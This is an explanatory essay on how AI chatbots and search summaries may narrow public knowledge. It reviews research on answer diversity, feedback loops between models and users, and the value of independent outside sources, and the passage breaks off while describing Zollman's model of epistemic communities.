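# Keeping AI-mediated knowledge open to outside perspectives

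## What counts as an outside perspective, and where can it enter an AI system?

AI-mediated knowledge is what people learn through systems that choose, summarise and rank what others have written. Examples include search engines that put an AI summary above their links and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems save readers a great deal of work, but they also stand between readers and the sources. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) calls the danger "knowledge collapse" and defines it as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and useful. On this account, an open archive does no good if nobody thinks it is worth visiting.

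One remedy is to deliberately restore neglected sources. Whether this works depends on what was missing and at what stage it was lost.

### From a question to an answer

Peterson gives the example of a chatbot that answers "monetary policy" when asked what causes inflation. The answer is not fabricated, but Peterson objects that it omits the other schools of economic thought, and a reader who has never heard of them has no reason to ask about them.

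Much of what determines the reply happens during training, long before the user types. A language model is a program that engineers train on text to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ...". The model's early guesses are close to random. Training repeatedly makes slight adjustments to its parameters, the large set of numbers that determines its predictions, and over enough text the guesses come to match the way people write. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the first stage alone used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion for Claude Opus 5.

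This general training produces a base model. Given the words "The main cause of inflation is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and those probabilities roughly follow how writers have continued such sentences. It gives a high probability to an explanation that appears in thousands of textbooks and a low, though usually not zero, probability to one that appears in a few dozen papers.

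A base model continues text rather than answering questions, so if given a question about inflation, it may well produce more exam questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs, Olmo 3, on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. In many systems people judge which answer is better, and Peterson suspects that they may by default prefer one simple answer to a range of perspectives. Training for short answers probably also narrows the range. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of Olmo 3 to give concise replies, which is presumably what most users want, but a concise reply about inflation can cover perhaps two causes.

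Many assistants also search before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks for documents and gives them to the model along with the question. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries when it uses outside search providers. The wording of these queries affects whose views are found, since a query about central banks will bring back different economists from a query about company profit margins. The system then passes only some of what it finds to the model. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) followed common practice by taking the top 20 Google results for a topic, so lower-ranked pages contributed nothing. They then matched paragraphs from those results to the user's prompt by similarity of meaning and passed the model up to 1,000 tokens,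 which is around 750 words.

The last step is decoding, which picks the words of the answer from the model's probabilities. Wright and colleagues used top-p sampling, with p set to 0.9. The program ranks the candidate words, keeps the shortest list whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and draws at random from that list. As an invented example, suppose that after "The main cause of inflation is" the model gives "money" a probability of 0.60, "demand" 0.25, "energy" 0.08 and "debt" 0.04, with the last 0.03 spread over other words. The first three add up to 0.93, so the list stops there. "Debt" had a 4 per cent chance, but now it cannot appear at that point in the sentence, however many people ask. It may still appear later, since an answer involves hundreds of such draws.

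### Unvoiced, absent, independent

An outside perspective is a claim, source or line of reasoning that a system's usual sources and defaults would leave out or rarely show. The term is relative to the system and implies nothing about a perspective's merit or how many people hold it. *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge*, an essay on the gaps in training data, gives the example of Hindi and Swahili, which the computing world treats as "low-resource" languages although hundreds of millions of people speak them. Something everybody in a region knows can therefore be an outside perspective to a chatbot. An injection is a deliberate step that puts such a perspective into the system's data, sources or answers. This includes a designer's decision to make outside perspectives more likely to appear during decoding, but not the chance appearance of one.

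Outsiders come in three kinds, and they call for different treatment.

Some outside perspectives are already inside the model. For example, economists who hold the fiscal theory of the price level trace inflation to public debt that people do not expect future budget surpluses to cover. They publish in ordinary journals, so the theory is almost certainly in the training data, and a chatbot can explain it to anyone who asks for it by name. But someone who asks only what causes inflation may never read about it, which makes it an unvoiced view. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) distinguishes "accessible" diversity, which ordinary prompting brings up, from "latent" diversity, which comes up when researchers keep asking and rule out every answer already given. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, for instance,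 but the models in the study kept returning Euclid's. An unvoiced view need not be independent of the usual ones. Fiscal theorists mostly work from the same national accounts and price indices as their opponents.

An absent source is in neither the training data nor the search results. Oral traditions and craft skills that nobody has written down are the clearest examples, but a subscriber-only newsletter on inflation also counts. Its author may hold the most conventional view in the profession and copy every figure from the central bank, so an absent source does not necessarily offer a rare or independently reached view. A source can also be partly absent. Peterson mentions Basilides, an early Christian teacher whom historians know only through texts that denounce and sometimes misrepresent him. A model trained on those texts can describe his teaching only as his opponents presented it.

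An independent source reaches its view separately from other sources, so an error in those sources doesn't make the same error more likely in this one. For example, a research group might measure inflation by collecting prices from online shops instead of using the statistical office's survey. If its report is easy to find online and its figure agrees with the official one, the source is neither absent nor unusual. But an answer that cites only five news stories, all repeating the official figure, leaves out the one source that could have revealed an error in that figure.

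The kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. Kirsten and colleagues suggest questioning the model persistently. If a view comes up, the model had it but was not voicing it. If none does, the model may lack the knowledge, or the questioning may have been too weak. The result is not always clear. Wright and colleagues compared models' answers with Wikipedia articles on topics from eight countries, and for five of the countries the answers reflected the English articles significantly more than the local-language ones. The local articles may well have been in the training data, in which case the models had the knowledge and English prompts failed to bring it out. Independence is even harder to establish because a text seldom shows where its author got the information, and counting documents doesn't distinguish twenty researchers who each checked a register from twenty websites that copied one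 another.

### Wording, opinion and fact

Two answers can make roughly the same claim in very different words, such as "Too much money is chasing too few goods" and "prices rise when the money supply outgrows output." To avoid counting differences in wording, Wright and colleagues used a model to split each answer into separate claims and a second program to group claims that imply each other. They use "epistemic diversity" to mean the variety of distinct claims about the world, with paraphrases counted as one claim.

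Opinions can also differ among people who agree on the facts. Two economists may agree entirely on what drove prices up last year but disagree about whether a central bank should accept some inflation to protect jobs.

People discover a mistake when they encounter a claim that conflicts with it or have some other reason to check it. Paraphrases of a false statement provide neither, because they are false too, and a reader who sees the statement in ten styles may only become more sure of it. A conflicting factual claim gives the reader a direct reason to check, since the two claims cannot both be right. Differences of opinion help indirectly. An opinion usually rests on factual premises that a reader can check, and people who want different outcomes look for different evidence. For example, an economist who would accept inflation to save jobs has a motive to ask how strongly raising interest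 rates really affects prices.

However, Kirsten and colleagues point out that a system can represent every group equally and still pass on only a small fraction of what those groups know.

### Four points of entry

Injection is possible at the training data, at retrieval, at generation and in the rules of admission.

In the training run that *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents, about 80 per cent of the text came from the web, and each source got a share in proportion to its size on disk. A model trained this way sees views in the proportions in which they were collected, so giving a rarer view more weight means adding documents or repeating them. There is some evidence that this would help. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on facts for which the web offers conflicting accounts, and the models gave all the accounts more often where more documents carried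 the rarer one. This evidence is correlational, and because most companies do not disclose their training data, Pan and colleagues counted documents in a public collection instead. Training is also too slow and expensive to repeat just to fix one omission. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million.

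Retrieval is much quicker than training. A document that appears online this morning can be used in an answer this afternoon, so retrieval is the natural way to add sources missing from the training data, provided the search finds them. Wright and colleagues found that retrieval added more variety on topics from some countries, including the United States, than on topics from others. They think this is likely because they searched from the US.

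Generation covers everything that shapes the answer once the model has its knowledge and its documents, including the instructions in the prompt, the decoding settings, and the design of the page. Post-training happens earlier but belongs here too, because it changes which of the possible answers the model gives. This is the stage at which to intervene for an unvoiced view. Intervening here doesn't help with an absent source, because no instruction can draw out the contents of a newsletter that is in neither the model nor the documents.

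Rules of admission decide which sources may enter the training data or search results. Companies write some of them. OpenAI says that it does not intentionally gather data from sources it knows to be behind paywalls, and that it filters out hate speech, adult content and spam. Site owners write others in a file called robots.txt, which they use to tell crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) to stay away, so a source may be absent because its owner chose to keep it out. Companies also get sources through contracts. Anthropic licenses text commercially, buys access to private collections and has used physical texts. It also says that it deliberately includes smaller languages such as Basque and Breton, which is an injection by any definition. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, published when the search feature launched, named the *Financial Times* and *Le Monde* among the company's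 publishing partners. The feature drew partly on content that partners supplied directly, though any website could choose to appear.

Researchers tend to leave admission, the decision to let material into a system, off their lists of remedies. Kirsten and colleagues name prompting, decoding, retrieval, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), post-training and interface design. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of work on rarely mentioned facts, covers rebalanced data, retrieval, changes to model architecture and direct edits to a model. Nearly all of these remedies work on material that has already been admitted.

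Much of the selection of training data is automatic. One filter in *OPEN-1B* uses educational-quality scores to keep roughly a quarter of web pages. For a later stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues crawled sites from hand-made lists of valuable ones, but still kept only the top 2.83 per cent of what they collected.

### What else comes in

A system that is open to neglected truths is also open to falsehoods, because the two look alike on the things a system can easily measure. Both appear in few documents, rank low in search results and have a low probability in the model. Any step that favours rare claims will therefore favour both, unless something other than rarity is used to tell them apart.

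Pan and colleagues built their test from web pages that a standard quality filter rejects. They sampled 4,127 conflicts between the rejected documents and generated 8,254 candidate questions. After an automatic check against the documents, a web search for independent authoritative support, a human review and the removal of duplicates, 1,094 questions remained. So the filter had been discarding accounts that authoritative sources support, and recovering them took three rounds of checking. Some of the questions removed were duplicates or faulty, so the losses don't measure how many of the accounts were false. Not everything that passed the checks is true, either. One question concerns Mother Teresa's date of birth, which one website gives as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. Other sources support both dates, but at most one is right.

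The same problem arises when models generate answers. When Kirsten and colleagues asked models for more names, such as those of well-known chemists, every model produced more valid names than it did by default. Some also produced many invalid names, and the invalid share reached 71 per cent for Qwen 2.5, an older open model.

Measures of diversity differ on whether an answer must be correct to count. Wright and colleagues count every distinct claim, true or false, and note that factuality needs separate attention. Kirsten and colleagues count only valid answers. This is more useful for correcting errors, but someone must specify beforehand which answers are valid. Mathematicians can do that for proofs about prime numbers, but economists have no agreed list of the causes of inflation.

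## How narrow are the answers people get from AI?

Researchers can measure how narrow AI answers are by collecting many of them, counting the different claims they contain, and comparing the result with another source. They need the comparison because there is no agreed list of, for example, the causes of inflation, so nobody can work out what share of them a chatbot leaves out. Wright and colleagues used this method to compare 27 AI systems with ordinary Google search. In the August 2026 revision of their paper, which covers 155 topics and about 70 million claims, they found that chatbots drew on a wider range of claims than they did three years earlier, but a narrower range than search.

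### Counting claims

Wright and colleagues built their prompts from templates that people had written for chatbots, such as "write me an essay about" a topic. They excluded requests for songs and the like, drew 200 templates at random and combined each with all 155 topics. Thirty topics were general, among them democracy, nuclear weapons and plastic waste. The other 125 were people and events from 12 countries, including the Falklands War, K-pop and the Ethiopian runner Kenenisa Bekele. Each system answered every prompt twice, once from what it had learned in training and once with retrieved web pages, for a total of 1.7 million answers across all systems.

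The researchers then split the answers into claims and grouped claims as paraphrases only if each implied the other. For example, "Claude Shannon founded information theory" belongs with "the founder of information theory is Claude Shannon", but not with "Claude Shannon, an American, founded information theory", because the first claim doesn't imply that he was American.

Both steps produce errors. Another model, which agreed moderately well with human raters, rated the quality of the splitting at 4.69 out of 5 and the grouping at 4.17. About 14 per cent of the ungrouped claims in the check should have been in a group. These missed matches make a source look more varied than it is, though this presumably affects every source.

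The score itself comes from ecology, where researchers use it to compare how many species live in different places. It is called Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims in group i. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims about the cause of inflation, and they fall into four groups of 25. Each share is 0.25, and the natural logarithm of 0.25 is −1.386. The sum is therefore 4 × 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.386, and the chatbot scores exp(1.386) = 4, which matches its four equally common claims.

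Suppose another chatbot blames the money supply 85 times and makes each of three other claims 5 times. The common claim contributes 0.85 × 0.163 = 0.138 and each rare one 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.150, for a total of 0.588. The score is exp(0.588), or about 1.8. A plain count would give both chatbots a 4, but the second is less varied than one that alternates evenly between two claims, which would score 2. The low score makes sense because a user who got a single claim from the second chatbot would hear about the money supply 85 per cent of the time.

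A sample of a given size captures a narrow source more completely than a varied one, because a varied source has many rare claims. Wright and colleagues estimated how complete each sample was, mainly from the number of claims that appeared only once, and trimmed the AI systems' samples to match the least complete of them. The search samples were often even less complete, which trimming can't fix, so search's true lead in variety is larger than the reported one.

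### Wider than before, narrower than search

Search scored 3,110 on average. The most varied AI system, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 2,621, so search was at least 18.7 per cent more diverse than any of the AI systems. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison and describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7 per cent less varied than Google, but the correct figure is about 16 per cent.

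Most systems were much further behind. In the statistical model that Wright and colleagues fitted to all the results, a typical system answering from memory scored about 940. But diversity increased in newer models in three of the four model families. The exception was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. GPT-5 was more than five times as diverse as GPT-4o, the OpenAI model before it in the study, which is evidence against the view that each generation of models is blander than the last.

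Retrieval also helped, adding about 660 points to the typical score. This is roughly 30 per cent of the gap to search, although the estimate for search has a wide margin of error. The gain was largest where the web pages were most varied. Across the 12 countries and the general topics, the correlation between the variety of the search results and the gain from retrieval was 0.73. So retrieval mostly passes on the variety in the search results, and a system that retrieves twenty near-identical pages will gain little.

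Oddly, small models scored about 220 points more than medium ones, and large models about 190 less. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same claims whenever a topic comes up. Small models may also score higher because they make more factual errors, which the score counts as variety. A developer who picked a small model for its variety might therefore just get more errors. This doubt applies less to the rise in scores over time, because newer models presumably make fewer factual mistakes.

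The models tilted towards English Wikipedia and did not significantly favour the local-language edition for any of the eight countries compared. But all the prompts were in English, so someone asking about Brazil in Portuguese, for example, might get different answers.

The gap with search describes what a large population could come across, rather than what any one person reads. The search baseline pools 40 web pages for each topic, but few people who search for "democracy" read that many, and nobody asks a chatbot about it in 200 different ways. Someone who opens the top two links may well learn less than someone who reads one good AI answer, and the study can't settle that. It can support the claim that if a million people move from search to chatbots, more of them will end up knowing the same things. That group-level result is the one that matters for a community that relies on at least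 one person knowing the awkward fact.

The score is also only a rough measure of outside perspectives. It counts the date the Berlin Wall fell, 9 November 1989, and the fact that this was a Thursday as two distinct claims, so an assistant that adds the weekday scores as more diverse without drawing on any new source. Some of GPT-5's improvement could come from added detail of this sort. Each topic needed a reasonably developed article on English Wikipedia, which excludes the obscure subjects where sources are most likely to be missing.

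The trend line ends in August 2025 with GPT-5, and the study includes no later models. It also includes none from Anthropic or from Google's Gemini series, though it does include Gemma, Google's family of open models.

### Asking a second chatbot

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps a reader who distrusts one chatbot to try another. From real chatbot conversations, they collected 26,070 requests that have no single right answer, such as a request for a slogan or a metaphor, and named the collection Infinity-Chat. They put 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and took 50 answers from each model to each request.

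The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Those two models belong to the same family, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, also shared whole phrases in an advertisement for iPhone cases.

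In the best-known example, 25 models responded to a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, their answers formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found this evidence weaker than it looks. Their main objection is that the random pairs of answers used for comparison, which scored 0.1 or 0.2 in Jiang and colleagues' study, were answers to different questions. Any two answers to the same question will score higher than that if they stay on topic, so a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it seems. Schaeffer and colleagues instead took pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per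 cent scored above 0.8.

That doesn't fully explain why the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues also took responses that the original team had shared from 43 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2 per cent of them, and the weaver and its relatives in only 3.3 per cent. The picture of two clusters was therefore wrong, because the responses have one dominant answer and many rare ones, much like those of the chatbot that blames the money supply 85 times in 100.

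Nobody has measured whether people would give more varied answers. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, going back at least to Heraclitus, and a roomful of people might use it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid online participants but dropped it because they suspected that most of the submissions came from AI. In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues state that their random pairs are not a matched baseline.

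Despite the criticism, a second chatbot still can't be relied on as an independent source. Different chatbots often have the same most common answer, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that the answer is right. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and training on other models' output as possible reasons for the agreement, but didn't test either.

Jiang and colleagues describe a pervasive sameness in AI answers, while Wright and colleagues report rising diversity. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the Hivemind study compares models without following them over time. The remaining disagreement comes from how diversity is measured. When Wright and colleagues applied the embedding method to their own collection of answers, most of the upward trend disappeared, as did the effects of model size and retrieval, though GPT-5 still stood out.

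Both methods measured the same answers, so the difference in results must come from the methods. Embeddings respond strongly to topic and wording. The statements that Claude Shannon is and is not the father of information theory have a similarity of 0.94, even though they contradict each other. Two essays on democracy can likewise contain quite different facts and look almost alike. An embedding may be good enough for slogans and metaphors, but counting claims is a better measure for facts, and the claim count shows improvement. Search results were more varied than the models' answers on both measures.

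### When readers rely on the cheap version

All of this describes what AI models produce, but knowledge collapse is a claim about how people's knowledge changes over time. The evidence for it is mostly theoretical. Several groups have built theoretical models in which narrow answers lead to narrower knowledge, each through a different mechanism.

In Peterson's model, AI can narrow public knowledge because its samples are cheaper. The model represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In every round, each of 25 people decides whether to pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample, or do without. The AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which cuts off more than 40 per cent of the curve. Public knowledge is the curve estimated from the latest 100 samples. People earn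 more when their sample brings the public curve closer to the true one, and they judge what each kind of sample is worth from recent results. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and starts by assuming that the existing public curve is the whole of knowledge.

Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 when they were 50 per cent cheaper.

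These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If no new generations arrive, the tails get thinner and then the loss stops. If the AI's samples reach two standard deviations from the middle, the effect is minimal. People who learn quickly what rare knowledge is worth can make up for a large discount, because there is more to gain from seeking out knowledge that fewer people hold.

That last mechanism is the hopeful part of the model, but it relies on a generous reward. Peterson compares the reward to a patent, in which whoever improves public knowledge is paid in proportion to the improvement. An economist who spends a year in the archives recovering a forgotten theory of inflation usually gets no such reward. The cut-off that the model assumes for AI may be too harsh, since the rise in diversity that Wright and colleagues measured suggests that real AI models are moving away from it. Peterson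 calls the curve a metaphor, so a distance of 0.22 is not a forecast.

Search results can also narrow a model's answers. *RAG Collapse (2026)* reports simulations in which this happens when the documents a model retrieves are its own writing. The same could happen with text that people write, if its ideas come from a model. For example, a journalist might ask ChatGPT to list the best films of all time and then write the article unaided. The article would put the model's list on the web under a human name, and no detector of AI text would catch it. If enough pages are written this way, retrieval will help less, so Wright and colleagues recommend limiting the amount of model-written text in the collections that systems search.

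### When the model learns from its users

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worry about a feedback loop between a chatbot and its users. For example, a woman might estimate from her own shopping that prices are up 6 per cent, and mention this to a chatbot. If the company trains the next version on users' conversations, her remark nudges the new version's answer towards 6. She takes that answer as independent confirmation and repeats the figure with more confidence. She has now counted her own evidence twice, and it will be counted again when the next version is trained.

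The formal version has one AI and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Users take a fresh, imperfect measurement at every step and never talk to each other. The AI gives each user's stated belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value. Everything turns on a single product:

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

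If it is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the estimates are certain to settle on a wrong value, because recycled evidence accumulates faster than new measurements and the group becomes too confident for anything to change its view. With 100 users, this happens whenever both weights exceed 0.1.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, for two reasons. "Somewhere else" covers any value other than the exact truth, so the theorem allows a group to lock in an error too small to matter. The threshold also assumes that an AI's certainty grows in proportion to its number of users. If the AI instead averages its users, giving each of 100 people a weight of 0.01, the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves, as some do. Qiu and colleagues also observe that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and that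 fact-checking and knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere both work against the loop.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from Reddit, and an AI authority summed up the group's views and reported them back. On all four topics the group ended up near one extreme. It is hard to know what this implies for humans, since language models may be more agreeable than the people they play.

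The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, from general ideas to specific ones. A set of messages counts as diverse if its concepts are on distant branches. The main analysis uses only concepts about morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, the diversity of what users write should start falling faster whenever the site switches to a new model version trained on newer human data. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch suggests that the switch caused it.

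They found a downward bend in diversity at all three switches they could test. Other measures of diversity mostly agreed for two of the switches and were mixed for the third, which involved a version of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users, all six estimates pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole year, messages to GPT-4 became less diverse on the main measure, while messages to GPT-3.5 became more diverse.

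These data can't establish the loop. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at some task and so attract more of it, which would narrow what people type without changing what they think. Half of the hypothesis is that new versions absorb beliefs from users of the old ones, and nothing in the data shows that this happened. The diversity of concepts in a message also doesn't show whether its author believes anything false. The models involved are several generations old, too. A company with its own chatbot could run a much better test by giving randomly chosen users different versions, as Qiu and colleagues suggest.

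### When nobody needs to learn

A chatbot could damage public knowledge even if every answer it gave were accurate. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is shared, like an understanding of how inflation works. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, like whether a particular family should fix its mortgage rate. A family that studies the mortgage question also learns something about inflation, and a little of that reaches other people through, for example, conversations and forum posts. The family doesn't count this benefit to others when it decides how hard to study. If an AI tells the family what to do about the mortgage, the family has less reason to study, and less general knowledge reaches other people.

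Acemoglu and colleagues track the stock of general knowledge, X, from one period to the next:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λ I eₜ) + Σ²

Here eₜ is the effort each person puts into learning, I is the size of the community that pools what it learns, λ is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less useful. In an invented example where X is 4, people's efforts add 1, and Σ² is 0.05, the right-hand side is 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, so next period's stock of knowledge is 1/0.25, which is again 4. If AI halves the contribution to 0.5, the right-hand side becomes 0.272 and the stock falls to about 3.7. The stock then keeps falling, because learning about one's own situation is less useful when one understands less about the world in general, so people put even less effort into learning in the next period.

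This ends in total collapse only if people cut back sharply enough. When general knowledge is already scarce, a 1 per cent fall in the benefit of studying has to reduce effort by more than 4 per cent. If people respond less than that, knowledge may shrink a good deal but doesn't vanish. If they respond more, there is a tipping point below which knowledge declines to nothing, and a sufficiently accurate AI removes the healthy state altogether.

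Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured this response. It probably varies widely by field, since doctors, for example, have to train no matter what their software can do. They also object to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That assumption already fails in some sciences, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite AI's role in designing proteins. In an extension of the model, they let AI generate general knowledge, so some knowledge survives even in the worst case. They argue that the erosion continues as long as AI is an imperfect substitute for human effort.

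The most relevant data come from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public. A 2024 study by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, reviewed by Kallel and El Louadi, found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. This partly fits the model's prediction. People are asking fewer questions in public, but they may be working through the same problems in private chats or company wikis, and they may use the time they save to solve harder problems and publish the solutions.

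The model implies, strangely, that society could be better off with slightly worse advice, because highly accurate personal advice discourages learning. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think this is politically hopeless, and it is hard to imagine a government ordering medical software to be less accurate based on a parameter nobody has estimated.

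A gentler remedy in the model is better pooling of what people learn. A larger I raises the stock of knowledge and makes collapse less likely, with no offsetting downside. But pooling everything in one place can leave people worse informed. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, compares a single global AI trained on everybody's beliefs with several local ones, each trained on a nearby community or a particular subject. In that paper's model, the local systems improve learning in every environment, and replacing them with the global one worsens learning about at least one thing.

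## Why would an outside view help a community find its errors?

John Stuart Mill gave the classic answer in *On Liberty* (1859). An opinion that a community silences may be true, or it may hold part of the truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it tend to forget why they believe what they do. Mill also wanted people to hear the opposing case from someone who believes it, because a teacher who only reports it will rarely present it at full strength.

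The philosopher Helen Longino argues in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that researchers in the same field share background assumptions. An assumption that all one's colleagues share is very hard to notice, so criticism of it usually has to come from people who don't share it. Longino treats objectivity as a property of communities rather than individuals. A community is objective to the extent that it provides public places for criticism, responds to that criticism, judges it by shared standards, and doesn't let power decide who deserves a hearing.

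Neither Mill nor Longino says how much difference one outsider makes. To work that out, it helps to split the argument into premises:

1. The community's existing sources share some of their errors.
2. The outsider's errors are independent of theirs.
3. The outsider is competent enough for the view to carry information.
4. The community gives the view some weight and has a way to test it.

An outside view helps a community find its errors only if several conditions hold. The existing sources must share errors, because otherwise they can already correct each other. The outsider can't have copied the usual figures, which would repeat the usual mistakes, or be guessing, which would add noise. Finally, even a good view changes nothing unless someone weighs and tests it.

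### What agreement is worth

Suppose 100 sources each estimate last year's inflation, and their errors all have the same variance, σ². If the errors were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the average estimate would have a variance of only σ²/100. But many of the sources probably rely on the same price survey. If the survey misses discounts in online shops, those sources will all overestimate inflation. The correlation r measures how closely two sources' errors move together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

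The average of n such sources has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1) r) / n

The term (n − 1) r is there because each source's error overlaps with those of the n − 1 others. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent sources that would be just as accurate:

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

When the correlation r between sources' errors is 0.3, 100 sources are worth 100/30.7, or about 3.26 independent ones. Adding another 100 sources of the same kind raises this only to about 3.29, and adding more can never raise it above 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Averaging removes the errors specific to each source but leaves the error they share.

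Adding one outsider, such as the research group that collects its own prices from online shops, raises the total from 3.26 to 4.26 if the outsider is as accurate as any one of the existing sources and its errors are independent of theirs. That increase is more than 25 times what the extra 100 insiders added.

However, the community gets this benefit only if it gives the outsider about 23 per cent of the weight, which is 1 divided by 4.26. If it counts the outsider as one voice in 101, the total rises to just 3.32. Counting every voice equally would be correct if the 100 sources were independent. A community that wrongly believes they are will think that its average has a typical error one-tenth the size of a single source's, when the true figure is more than half. The shared error thus makes the community overconfident, which leads it to ignore the outsider who could have exposed the error.

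The value of 0.3 for r is invented, and the results depend on it. If r is 0.1, the 100 sources are worth about nine independent ones, and the outsider deserves only about 10 per cent of the weight.

Shared errors weaken votes as well as averages. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority vote among independent jurors, each more likely to be right than wrong, becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) cites Ladha's 1992 result that correlation between voters weakens the theorem. The paper also reports that language models correlate substantially more within families than across them, so a model from another family is a better check than one from the same family. But it may still be a poor check, because Jiang and colleagues often found models from different companies giving similar answers.

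### Almost independent, almost as good

Even a little shared error greatly reduces the benefit of adding an outsider. If the outsider's error has a correlation of 0.1 with each insider's, the best achievable total drops from 4.26 to 3.73, which removes more than half of the gain. At 0.3, the outsider is equivalent to a 101st insider and adds less than 0.001. This matters when choosing whom to include, because an unusual view may not be independent. The fiscal theorists, for example, disagree with their opponents but use the same price indices.

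The outside group's accuracy matters too. Suppose its typical error is twice as large as an insider's, perhaps because it samples only a few shops. Its variance is then four times as large, and it is worth a quarter of an independent source. With the right weight, about 7 per cent, it still helps slightly and brings the total to 3.51 independent sources. But if the community gives it 23 per cent, the right weight for an outsider as accurate as an insider, the total falls to about 2.5, which is lower than if the community had ignored the group.

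*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found a similar pattern when pooling language models' votes on multiple-choice questions (767,520 answers) and a set of digital forensics tasks. Roughly equal weights worked well for models of similar accuracy that made different mistakes. On the forensics tasks, the pair with the highest accuracy had a wide gap between its members, and pooling helped only at weights from one-twelfth to one-sixth.

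A real community seldom knows any of these numbers. It also can't average most of the views it meets, since there is no midpoint between blaming inflation on public debt and blaming it on company profits. Usually an outsider only gives it a disagreement. If the statistical office reports inflation of 3 per cent and the online-shop group reports 5, the community can't tell from the gap who made the mistake. Someone has to investigate, and it can easily happen that nobody in the community has a reason to.

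### Who keeps testing?

Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied this problem with a model adapted from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Medical researchers choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. They can learn which only by trying the new one. Every round has the same steps:

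1. Each researcher uses whichever treatment seems better at the moment.
2. Each sees how well it worked.
3. Each also sees the results of the colleagues they are in contact with.
4. Each updates their belief about the new treatment using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

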